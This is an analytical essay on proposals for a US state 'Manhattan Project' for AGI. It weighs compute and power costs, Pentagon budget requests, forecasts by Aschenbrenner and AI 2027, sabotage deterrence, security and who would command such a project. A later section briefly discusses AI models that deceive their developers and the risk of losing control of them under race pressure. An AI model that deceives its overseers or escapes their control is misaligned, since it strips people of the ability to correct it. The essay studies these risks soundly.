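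The Apollo comparison is too generous. The 0.8% of GDP is for all of NASA, and the Congressional Research Service's budget figure would put even that at only about 0.6%. Apollo alone peaked at about 0.4%, the same as the Manhattan Project. At that share, or $122 billion a year, the first calculation gives 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is half as much but still about 150 times the compute used to train Grok 3. Three years at $244 billion would also cost $732 billion, more than twice the GDP equivalent of the entire Manhattan Project, which stayed near its peak for only about a year. A program with that wartime pattern of spending would therefore have less money to spend.

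### Chips and electric power

The researchers thought electricity was the most likely physical obstacle, but not a decisive one. They estimated that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Energy companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in the United States in 2027. The researchers thought the government could concentrate enough of that capacity in one place, pay extra for speed and use the Defense Production Act to get the equipment first.

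The 7.4-gigawatt estimate looks too low. An H100 server uses 10,200 watts for eight chips, so 27 million H100s would draw about 34 gigawatts, or 38 with cooling and other overhead. Newer chips would have to be five times as efficient to bring that down to 7.4, but the assumed gains of 40% a year would make them less than three times as efficient after three years. The rest of the reduction seems to come from treating chips that run at 40% of full speed as if they used only 40% of their power. In practice, chips that are waiting for data still draw a lot of electricity. Without the 40% power assumption, the project would need about 18 gigawatts, twice the planned gas capacity.

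The Manhattan Project used about 0.9% of the country's electricity, according to a figure from the physicist Cameron Reed that Wellerstein cites. The AI project would use a larger share of what the country now generates, about 1.5% at 7.4 gigawatts and more than 3.5% at 18 gigawatts.

Berg and Ho also suggested that the government could requisition power from existing plants under the Act. The Act no longer allows requisitions, so this would need a new law. The government could still place priority orders for turbines, which would probably help more because existing plants already have customers.

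They listed several other limits. A war over Taiwan might persuade the government to start the project, but it could also cut off the supply of chips. They did not estimate how much such a large buyer would raise prices. They also noted that developers need a series of smaller runs to find out what goes wrong before making a model hundreds of times larger, and suggested that this was part of the reason OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected.

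### What has changed since 2025

Computing has become cheaper. Suppose the government spends $129 billion, one year of the Manhattan Project's cost as a share of today's GDP, and keeps a fifth for staff, electricity and other costs. If a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips costs about $4 million, including its share of the building, the rest would buy about 26,000 racks, or 1.9 million chips. At 40% of their peak speed of 5 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second each, the chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁸ calculations in 100 days, 60 times Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. They would need around 3.7 gigawatts, at two kilowatts per chip. At Berg and Ho's prices, the same computing would have cost nearly twice as much in the first year.

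That assumes there are chips to buy. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026. In 2025 a national project could plausibly have doubled the money going into American AI hardware. A $129 billion program would now add about an eighth to worldwide spending and would compete with other buyers for the same chips. *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's list of its research, includes an estimate that demand for running AI models is growing much faster than the capacity to meet it.

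More spending also can't make up for lost time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. Crusoe's site in Abilene was due to reach its planned size about two years after construction began, and Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years. The Manhattan Project went from almost no employees to peak employment in 22 months, roughly the time it now takes to build one very large data center. The 2027 date in the original estimate depended on the government pooling computers that companies were already going to own, which it had not begun to do by December 2026.

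Pooling computing power is now the stronger part of the case for a national project. Berg and Ho thought that consolidating existing chips, with little other help, would bring larger models about a year sooner by giving the biggest project four to five times as much computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the companies best known for racing to AGI, together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Epoch AI expects the leading developers' share to grow over the next few years. As it does, a national project would gain less from pooling.

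## Does any federal AI spending reach the level that forecasts of a national AI project assume?

No federal AI spending comes close to that level. The largest item is the Pentagon's request for $46 billion of government-owned AI infrastructure in fiscal 2027, which Congress has not funded. The request equals about 0.14% of GDP, roughly a third of the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. Companies around the world were investing in AI at a rate of nearly $1 trillion a year.

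Federal spending matters to people who forecast AI progress because a government could change the pace suddenly. Many of them expect a "takeoff", a period when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI and progress becomes much faster. More computing power would speed up a takeoff, but companies can add it only as fast as investors and chip factories allow. A state could buy a lot at once, or make companies pool what they already have. Berg and Ho found that by the end of 2027 a national project could reach a scale of training run that Epoch AI had earlier considered for 2030.

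A government could also slow AI development. The forecasters at FutureSearch, who adapted the models behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expected AI to match the best programmers later than the scenario predicts, partly because they expected government intervention.

### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

In *The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, the leading companies to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought that around 2026 or 2027 officials would start seriously asking whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project.

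In another essay, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he estimated that global AI investment would grow from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. He projected that by 2030 the largest training cluster would cost over $1 trillion and use more than 20% of the electricity the United States produced in 2024. He expected companies to pay for most of the early growth, but suggested that the trillion-dollar cluster might require "a national consortium". He thought AGI would probably need a cluster costing $100 billion or less.

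Aschenbrenner expected the government to step in out of fear, for example if AI hacked critical systems or helped a novice make a biological weapon, or if officials discovered that Chinese spies had infiltrated the American labs. He argued that no startup could protect its models from a determined state, and that no chief executive should have sole command of something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. These arguments would apply even if companies could pay for everything themselves.

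He also expected the government to act late and then very quickly. In March 2020 Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP within weeks of officials dismissing the coronavirus. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort began in December 1941, more than two years after Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. If AI follows this pattern, a small federal AI budget in 2026 is weak evidence of how much the government will spend in 2028.

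This makes the forecast hard to test before its deadline. He also left the project's form open, allowing for something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, so a generous reader could count almost any close partnership as the project. His predictions of a merger and trillions from Congress are much easier to check.

### What AI 2027 assumed

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research. They wrote it as a forecast, not a recommendation. Governments get involved in stages:

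- **Mid-2026:** China begins to nationalize its AI research, and eventually brings its best researchers together under one company.
- **Late 2026:** the Pentagon buys more from OpenBrain directly, slowed by its own procurement rules.
- **February 2027:** White House officials discuss nationalizing OpenBrain and decide it is too early. China steals one of the company's models, and military and intelligence staff join its security team.
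- **August 2027:** the White House draws up a plan to take the data centers of trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain.
- **October 2027:** after a leak about a dangerous model, company executives and government officials form a joint committee to manage OpenBrain.

AI 2027 gives no federal budget for a national AI project. It puts the cost of all the AI computing in use worldwide at $1 trillion in late 2026, including $200 billion at the fictional company OpenBrain. It labels these figures capital expenditure, but they measure the total cost of owning the computers, so they aren't directly comparable to a year's investment.

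The August plan shows why a state project might need little public money. It would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. At a growth rate of fourfold a year, the company would need about eight months to expand its computing that much on its own. But the scenario has the White House relying on the Defense Production Act, which no longer lets the government requisition property. A real president would need a new law, the companies' consent, or a very bold reading of the power to allocate facilities.

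In the more hopeful of the story's two endings, the president uses the Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, according to a passage quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*. Gyges, a critic of the scenario, reads this as a version of OpenAI's business plan. The objection has some force, since the leading company would gain the most from a forced merger and would have good reason to call it a matter of national security. This is a reason to be careful when a leading company recommends such a merger, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

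### How the forecasts have held up

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecast, found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, although growth in computing power was mostly on schedule. It moved the predicted takeoff from 2027 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90% of the prediction and called the section on China "more of a miss". The team members aren't China experts, but they thought they would probably have heard if Beijing had merged its AI companies.

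*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, puts the joint committee 30 months later. If the government's steps, like the technology, come at 75% of the predicted pace, the committee would come after 40 months, in August 2028. By the same arithmetic, December 2026 corresponds to July 2026 in the story, when the US government had done very little. The lack of a state project so far is therefore weak evidence against the scenario. The lack of a Chinese project is stronger evidence, because the scenario makes that project a main reason for the Americans to race.

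The team has also stopped including political delays in its forecasts, which now estimate when each milestone would arrive if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. Its newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, assumes that the government takes the team's advice, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it is "not a prediction, it's a recommendation".

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) found in May that most of the predictions about technology and infrastructure in Aschenbrenner's essays had come true or were on track, but that most of the political ones had not come true or had gone the other way. The labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, the democracies had formed no AI coalition, and the government had loosened its export controls. Dubach called this verdict provisional because some of the deadlines are still ahead. A two-year scorecard on the Effective Altruism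 Forum also left two predictions open, which its author identified in a comment as AGI by 2027 and the government project.

### The Pentagon's $46 billion

The Pentagon's request is for "sovereign" AI infrastructure, meaning computers and data centers that the government owns instead of renting from cloud companies. The administration wants to replace "fragmented computing systems" with a single architecture, according to MeriTalk. Reporters have also cited figures of $29.5 billion and $4.2 billion, which are parts of the same $46 billion. RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency, went through the budget documents and published a breakdown that adds up:

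| Part | Amount | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| "AI Arsenal" | $29.5 billion | Supercomputers and specialized AI chips |
| Data centers | $12.3 billion | New and upgraded buildings, with cooling, power and secure rooms for classified work |
| Defense-wide procurement line | $4.2 billion | Modular data centers, cabling and encryption devices |

The distinction between the first two rows is slightly unclear. In DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, officials describe the AI Arsenal as including construction at several sites as well as the first chips to go inside. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* treats the smallest part, $4.2 billion, as the price of the whole foundation, when it is about 9% of it. The article also notes that this line had no funding in fiscal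 2025 or 2026, so Congress had no track record by which to judge the Pentagon's request.

A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the new computers would support AI across the federal government. The department is already working to use commercial models for planning battles, detecting threats and managing supplies. Much of that work is classified, so the models have to run on computers in buildings secured against spies.

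Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, made a similar case to congressional leaders in May. He asked for "strategic compute", a dedicated government supply of chips, data centers and power, and compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. He cited Los Alamos, which could run OpenAI's o3 model for national security research because it already had a suitable supercomputer. OpenAI gains if the government has more places to run its models. But Lehane was right that data centers take longer to build than models take to improve, so an agency that waits for a model before ordering computers will be late.

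This use of the money is far from a project to build AGI, even though the hardware could probably train a frontier model. At the earlier estimate of about $4 million for a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, including its share of the building, $46 billion would buy about 830,000 chips, eight times as many as the Energy Department plans for Solstice. If all the chips were in one place and ran at 40% of their peak speed for 100 days, they would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ calculations, nearly 30 times Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. In practice the Pentagon would spread the chips over several sites, pay extra for security and use them mostly to run models that companies had already trained. The government would get something like the secure data centers Aschenbrenner proposed, but not the merged team of researchers he wanted to put in them.

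The $46 billion request is more than three times what the Manhattan Project spent in its biggest year, in 2026 prices, but matching the 1940s effort as a share of GDP would take about $129 billion a year. The Pentagon also asked for $2.4 billion for classified "AI-enabled deterrence" and $500 million for projects to speed up its use of AI. Lehane's letter cites a New York Times report that the White House had approved $9 billion for spy agencies to catch up on AI. Adding these and the $1.2 billion request for the Energy Department's AI office to the $46 billion gives about $59 billion, which is less than half of $129 billion, even assuming that none of the items overlap and that Congress funds them all.

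### Why it depended on reconciliation

The Pentagon asked for $1.45 trillion and expected $350 billion of it to come through reconciliation. That $350 billion included all $46 billion for AI infrastructure. Jules Hurst, the official acting as the department's comptroller, told reporters that the department had deliberately put critical priorities there to have more flexibility in how and when it spent the money. That flexibility is attractive for technology that changes every few months.

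Republicans had also used reconciliation the year before, to pass about $150 billion for defense. Congress meant that money to last ten years, but the Pentagon used it all in one. That annoyed some Republican lawmakers, whose votes the Pentagon needed for a package more than twice the size.

The plan ran into trouble almost immediately. In April, Senate Budget Committee chair Lindsey Graham left extra defense money out of a reconciliation bill for fiscal 2026 (Liang 2026, *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*). Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, said the military should be funded through the regular appropriations process. By June, Senate appropriators were calling the reliance on reconciliation "a terrible risk" (Novelly 2026, *'A terrible risk': Senate appropriators dim prospects of another defense reconciliation bill*).

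House appropriators called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk, and argued that annual bills should pay for things the Pentagon has to keep buying. AI chips are one example. If a chip loses its value in four years, as Epoch AI's analysts assume, replacing the AI Arsenal's hardware would cost about $7 billion a year. A single large payment would cover building the computers, but later Congresses would have to fund the replacements.

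In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a defense bill worth nearly $1.1 trillion, which moves almost $69 billion of the reconciliation request into regular spending. MeriTalk's report on the bill mentions $47.2 billion for munitions, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defense program and $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, but no AI infrastructure. If nearly all of those sums came out of the $69 billion, about $7 billion would remain, which may include some AI computing but nothing close to $46 billion.

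The House Armed Services chairman, Mike Rogers, said after the election that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He thought any smaller bill would have to deal with the costs of Venezuela and Iran. Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on McConnell's subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation, Defense Daily reported. Democrats will control both chambers from January and could decide whether to use reconciliation. They are unlikely to use it for Trump's defense plans, since Coons had already opposed the size of the request.

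The $46 billion is therefore very unlikely to arrive in the form the Pentagon wanted. Hurst had said in the spring that the department would work out a new strategy with the White House and Congress if reconciliation failed. The remaining route is the regular defense bill, where AI infrastructure would have to compete for money with missiles that the military has been using up in a war. Within two weeks, the White House had issued what *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) described as two of the most ambitious AI directives in American history, but finding the money for them is much harder than issuing them.

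### Has private money removed the need for a state project?

Epoch AI estimates that by May 2026 companies were investing nearly $1 trillion a year in AI, or about 3% of US GDP. That is about twice what Aschenbrenner expected for 2026, roughly what he expected for 2027, and more than seven times the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP.

The comparison is slightly unfair because it sets worldwide spending against US GDP. Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that four companies, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, would spend over $400 billion on AI in 2026. That is about 1.2% of US GDP, or three times the Manhattan Project's wartime share, and it may be too low given how quickly spending has grown. All of these totals are estimates because companies report capital spending as a whole, which for Amazon includes warehouses.

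Companies spending $1 trillion a year would match the Pentagon's $46 billion in about two and a half weeks. For now, private spending has largely removed the financial need for a state project. Administration officials seem comfortable with this. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, compares countries on measures that include AI investment, as part of an account of how the United States is to keep its lead.

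But private money may not be enough forever. If investment reached the $8 trillion that Aschenbrenner forecast for 2030, it would equal a quarter of today's US GDP. His own precedent of British railways suggests a limit. Private investors put about 40% of Britain's GDP into them between 1841 and 1850, an average of around 4% a year. AI investment is already close to that share, and an eightfold rise would take it far higher. In March 2026 Jamie Harris's evaluation of the essays, *How did Leopold do*, put the highest AI revenue of any company at about $60 billion a year. Aschenbrenner had expected a big company to reach $100 billion by mid-2026. If revenue falls too far behind, investors will stop funding the next round.

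In November 2025, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) reported that OpenAI wanted a 35% tax credit for chip manufacturing to cover data centers, AI servers and parts for the electricity grid. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a government "backstop" for data center financing, then withdrew the remark. White House officials indicated that they weren't considering one, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A loan guarantee would cost the government little while the AI boom lasted but a great deal if it ended. A state project might therefore begin with the government rescuing data centers rather than commissioning them.

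Private investment also does not answer Aschenbrenner's other arguments. A company with $200 billion of computers still has to keep its models from Chinese spies, and its executives would still control a very powerful technology. The *AI 2027* team doubted in mid-2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached even the middling level of security it had expected, because neither was secure against its own AI agents. Private money has postponed the need for public funding, perhaps for several years, but it has made the question of who controls AI more urgent.

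### Which parts have happened

The table compares the main steps in the two forecasts with the position in early December 2026.

| Step | Forecast date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| China merges its AI research under state control | Mid-2026 (*AI 2027*) | No good evidence of it |
| The Pentagon works more closely with AI companies | Late 2026 (*AI 2027*) | Under way, with a public fight over Anthropic's terms |
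| Officials examine unreleased models | February 2027 (*AI 2027*) | Under way since the summer |
| Officials tighten control of a leading model for security reasons | February 2027 (*AI 2027*) | Done in June 2026, then reversed after 18 days |
| Officials consider taking over a company | February 2027 (*AI 2027*) | Partial: they reportedly discussed buying shares |
| Companies merge or pool their computing power | 2027 or 2028 (Aschenbrenner) | Not done |
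| Congress appropriates trillions | 2027 or 2028 (Aschenbrenner) | Not done |
| One project runs under a single chain of command | 2027 or 2028 (Aschenbrenner) | Not done |

The government has been ahead of *AI 2027* on restrictions. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that it had predicted "something like the fight over Fable". He has an interest in saying so, but officials in both cases did worry about powerful hacking tools and foreign rivals. In the story, the White House keeps the leading company close and puts its own people on the security team, but in June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two of its best models, which slowed the company down.

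Officials examine unreleased models under a nominally voluntary system. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stressed that the June order authorizes no mandatory licensing. Talk of government ownership also stayed at an early stage. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June that senior officials had discussed taking stakes in major AI companies, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested voluntarily giving the government shares. A minority stake would give the government a share of the profits but wouldn't merge any laboratories.

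The steps taken so far are mostly ones a president can take quickly, using existing laws and very little money. The remaining steps require Congress to provide money or companies to give up their independence, and nobody has yet persuaded either to do so. That could change quickly after a serious AI attack or theft, which both forecasts assume. In *AI 2027*, the government takes control through contracts and a joint committee, so the project might not appear in the federal budget.

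## Would a Manhattan Project for AGI be wise?

A Manhattan Project for AGI would probably not be wise in the form the commission proposed. Its program would mainly have given AI companies more money and faster deliveries of equipment, and they were already raising the money themselves. The case for a state program focused on keeping AI secure and under control is better, but that case depends on claims about the future that nobody can check yet.

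Anyone who wants a Manhattan Project for AGI has to believe most of the following:

- The first country to have AGI would gain a large and lasting advantage.
- A rival, which in practice means China, will get there first unless the United States hurries.
- Private companies are too slow to do the job, or too easy to steal from.
- A government program would be faster or safer.

The commissioners called for a race but did not argue for one at length. Aschenbrenner defended all four claims, and wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The fullest case is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security. They interviewed over 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and special forces operators, about how the government could build superintelligence,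 in the researchers' sense of the word. They blacked out several passages, including much of their discussion of the tools the project would use to hold rivals back, so outsiders can't judge whether that part of the plan would work.

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposed a more optimistic version in January 2025. Its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* recommended several AGI "moonshots" at once, arguing that AGI is not purely a contest of hardware and that the country could afford more than one. It also proposed a large AGI cluster on a military base, with a general in charge and the president's AI czar overseeing it, whereas the commissioners had not specified who would run their project.

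### How long would the lead last?

Harris and Harris expect superintelligence to bring a "decisive, and possibly permanent strategic advantage". The atomic bomb brought a temporary advantage, as the United States had the only nuclear weapons for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. During those years, the Soviet Union still tightened its control of Eastern Europe.

A reasonable reply is that a small lead in AI could grow because, unlike a bomb, an AI that does AI research may help its owner build the next one. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes a possible result in war, in which one side has a system that gets through the other's cyber defenses, disables its command networks and outperforms anything it has.

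Matt Chessen of RAND and Craig Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief AI officer, call this picture of a "wonder weapon" "both dangerous and misguided" in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025). They expect AGI to be useful in countless fields, so they think the country that applies it best will gain the most. Jackson (2026) similarly argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country's long-run benefit from AI is its gains minus the damage from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that lost the race to build the best model could still come out ahead by handling those problems better.

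The two sides mostly disagree about how abruptly AI will improve once it does most of the research. If a lead of a few months can become impossible to close, Aschenbrenner is right to worry about who is first. If chips, factories and organizations' slow adoption of new tools hold everyone back, Chessen and Martell are right. So far no one has gained a lead that large. La Nación's *Qué tienen en común la IA y el proyecto Manhattan* (2026) reports a US government estimate that the best Chinese models are about nine months behind, even though American companies have far more computing power. This is some evidence against runaway leads, but weak evidence about what will happen after AI takes over the research.

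The belief that AGI would bring an overwhelming and enduring advantage can be dangerous even if it is false. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that this belief would drive countries into an all-out race. They would rather make the American AI industry resilient, an idea inspired by the Cold War. Nuclear rivals became less nervous once each could survive a first strike and still respond, for example with missiles on submarines. Similarly, a country that could ride out a rival's AGI breakthrough would have less reason to panic about one.

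### Would a rival get there first?

The public evidence that China was racing to AGI is thin. Harris and Harris disagree, and their strongest evidence is a Chinese investment in AI infrastructure that they value at $275 billion and think could be the first decisive move toward a national superintelligence strategy. But the sum was 1 trillion yuan, or about $137 billion at the official exchange rate. They doubled it by converting at purchasing power parity, which makes sense for salaries and concrete but not for imported chips. The money was also financing that the state-owned Bank of China had offered to the whole AI industry over five years, which looks more like ordinary industrial policy than an attempt to build superintelligence.

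The original Manhattan Project began from a similar fear about Germany. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, but in November 1944 Allied investigators found documents showing that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb. Nobody could have been sure of that in 1942. A government considering an AGI project may likewise end up racing a rival program that doesn't exist, but it may start too late if it waits for proof.

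An American program meant to beat China to AGI could also prompt China to start racing for it. Harris and Harris accept that a program would invite China to speed up, but doubt that the Chinese government "could be much more forward-leaning" than it already was. But if the commission's staff are right that Beijing has put spreading AI through the economy first, China could do much more to pursue AGI, and a public American race would give it a good reason to. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that a race is under way, and argues that even winning one might not bring the domination its supporters expect.

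### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) made the best-known argument against the project. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI before he became Meta's AI chief. Schmidt's involvement is a little surprising because his think tank had recommended AGI moonshots two months earlier.

Hendrycks and his co-authors reason that other states have cause to fear an American superintelligence because the United States could use it to dominate them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. A rival would therefore try to stop the project before it finished, by corrupting training runs, hacking the data centers or, at the extreme, bombing them. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks's summary of the case, adds that the data centers would be easy to find and that many American researchers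 have family in rival countries or would fail a security check. He and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks also told Lawfare that neither side could count on a substantial lead, which makes racing ahead a fragile strategy.

Harris and Harris agree with much of this. Everyone they consulted thought that the project's electricity use would make it impossible to hide, and intelligence specialists told them that splitting it among several sites would leave the links between the sites exposed. But they want the project to go on the offensive from its first day to delay China's work, because China would probably sabotage even a private company that came close to superintelligence. They have a point, since the risk of sabotage applies to any American superintelligence project, not only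 a state one. Still, a race announced by Congress would make it easier for Beijing to decide that it was time to act.

Readers of Hendrycks's summary raised good objections to the theory. A state could put its computers deep underground and disconnect them from outside networks. Cyberattacks rarely disable anything for more than a few weeks, and there are dozens of large data center sites. It would also be hard to tell from outside whether a project was about to succeed or still catching up with older AI systems. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose making the threat more dependable by building data centers far from cities, opening them to some scrutiny and telling rivals in advance how a conflict would escalate. Those measures would require a fair amount of cooperation between countries that are threatening each other.

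RAND researchers were uneasy about MAIM for a different reason. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) explains that it relies on preventive sabotage. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack that everyone can see, but MAIM's trigger would be a research program whose progress outsiders have to guess, and a wrong guess could start a war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead.

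If sabotage is unreliable, the threat of it is a weaker reason to avoid the project. But a failed attack can still do a lot of damage or lead to retaliation, so a state that openly tries to build AGI first has to be ready for one.

### Who can keep a secret?

The best argument for government involvement is that companies are bad at protecting their models from foreign governments. Harris and Harris think China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American labs. One researcher told them about a running joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on all its work. American intelligence agencies can't lawfully spy on American companies, but Chinese agencies face no such limit, so the Chinese government may sometimes know more about a new OpenAI model than the American government does. Harris and Harris also report that a $20,000 physical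 attack could disable a multibillion-dollar site for six months, and that fixing the weakness would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

Most of this comes from anonymous interviews, which makes it hard to check, and people who worry about security are more likely to give such interviews. Even if only half of it were true, the situation would be bad.

State control would not guarantee secrecy, though. Despite the Army's tight security at Los Alamos, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb. Researchers would also be harder to replace than they were in the Manhattan Project. Harris and Harris say a large fraction of the researchers at leading American labs are Chinese nationals, and a project that excluded them would lose some of its best staff to companies or other countries. Hendrycks thinks that keeping out a determined superpower is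 so expensive that it would seriously slow American AI, and that keeping out terrorists and disloyal employees matters more.

The government could also improve security without taking over. Harris and Harris recommend steps "even without a full national project", such as better protection for existing labs and a direct channel between researchers and officials. They think nobody can upgrade an existing data center to the standard they want, though, so the government might have to help build a new one. The commissioners didn't ask for a security program like this, which would cost much less than a program to acquire AGI.

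### Could the government run it?

Most of the energy, defense and national security specialists whom Harris and Harris interviewed, including some in government, thought the government would run such a project badly day to day. In their view, AI moves too fast and agencies hire and spend too slowly. If a single department had to be in charge, they thought it would probably be the Energy Department, which now leads Genesis. It would supervise the project from a distance but closely oversee security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

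Their funding plan also differs greatly from that of the 1940s project. They estimated that the project would cost significantly more than the $300 billion the big cloud companies were due to spend in 2025, and doubted that Congress would pay. Investors would therefore fund the capabilities work and earn profits from any model that was safe to sell, while the government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors neglect. They expected Congress to provide huge sums only after AI had done something comparable to a weapon of mass destruction, when it would be too late to build a secure project.

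The most thorough advocates of a state project would leave most of the building to companies, which weakens the claim that the government would be faster at building AGI. The government's one clear advantage in speed is that it could pool computing power now split among competing companies. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* favors a model in which the state doesn't direct the work at all. In Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program for coronavirus vaccines, the government placed large advance orders and paid for factories while several companies developed competing vaccines.

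### Safety under pressure

Harris and Harris describe the labs' plan for building superintelligence as fairly simple, since it is mostly to automate AI research. They call the plan for controlling it "a lot murkier". The labs would need reliable ways to detect deception inside a model and remove its cause rather than merely hide the deception, which Harris and Harris think would take major breakthroughs. The same methods would then have to work on each more capable generation.

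A race makes these problems harder because it gives people reasons to ignore them. A project leader who finds signs of deception in a model might patch the behavior and carry on, since stopping to understand it could take months. Harris and Harris expect this temptation and want the head of AI control to report directly to the project's leaders.

A race can also make enormous risks look acceptable. Suppose a president thinks that defeat by China would be exactly as bad as losing control of the AI, and that going slowly means a 30% chance of defeat. If racing removed that chance, it would look worthwhile even if it added 25 percentage points to the risk of losing control. During the Manhattan Project, some physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who led much of the research, later said that he would have stopped if the odds were worse than about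 three in a million. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite his threshold when they warn that a race would raise people's tolerance for disaster. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026), but this is a judgment, whereas Compton's colleagues could calculate that the atmosphere wouldn't ignite.

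Advocates reply that a lead is good for safety because the country in front has time to stop and fix problems. That is true if the leader does stop. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre disputes a more basic assumption, that the state that builds AGI will be able to control it. If it can't, it gains nothing by building AGI first.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the advocates' own premise counts against a race. If superintelligence would give one country decisive power over the rest, China's leaders can work that out too and would accept great risks to avoid losing, leaving both sides with less safety and a greater risk of war. If the advantage would be modest, the race is less dangerous, but there is also much less reason to run it. The argument is good, but it doesn't address people who think China will race whatever the United States does. They believe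 the danger already exists and that coming second would add to it, so evidence about Chinese intentions matters a great deal.

### Who would give the orders?

Harris and Harris admit that their project could fail even if the technical work succeeded. An official with a four-year appointment might end up with more power than any leader in history. They want safeguards set up in advance, including a rule about how many people must independently approve a major decision, protection for whistleblowers, and a ban on anyone using the most persuasive models alone. But they concede that checks take time and that secrecy limits how many people can take part in decisions. The wartime project is a poor guide to oversight because Congress funded it almost blindly.

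Chessen and Martell think that secret, centralized development is incompatible with democracy, which depends on spreading power around. Aschenbrenner and others counter that the alternative is control by a handful of unelected chief executives. Ackerman (2026) now raises the same worry from the left, arguing in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* for public ownership because he doesn't want "oligarchs" to control something he regards as a weapon of mass destruction.

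Putting a president in charge of AGI instead of a chief executive doesn't settle the concern about one person controlling it. Gibbons notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole power to launch nuclear weapons, and that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree. A state AGI project with one person in charge would concentrate power in the same way.

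### Where the comparison with the bomb fails

By 1942 physicists were fairly confident that enough uranium-235, brought together quickly, would explode. They still had to find out how much they needed and how to make it. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) argues that a crash program can greatly speed up AGI only once researchers understand the problem well enough to have a similar roadmap. If governments came to believe that researchers had one, they might suddenly become secretive and lose interest in cooperation. Many people in the AI labs think they have a roadmap for building AGI, but few of them would claim to have one for controlling it. A crash program could therefore speed up the building of AGI while the work of controlling it remained open-ended.

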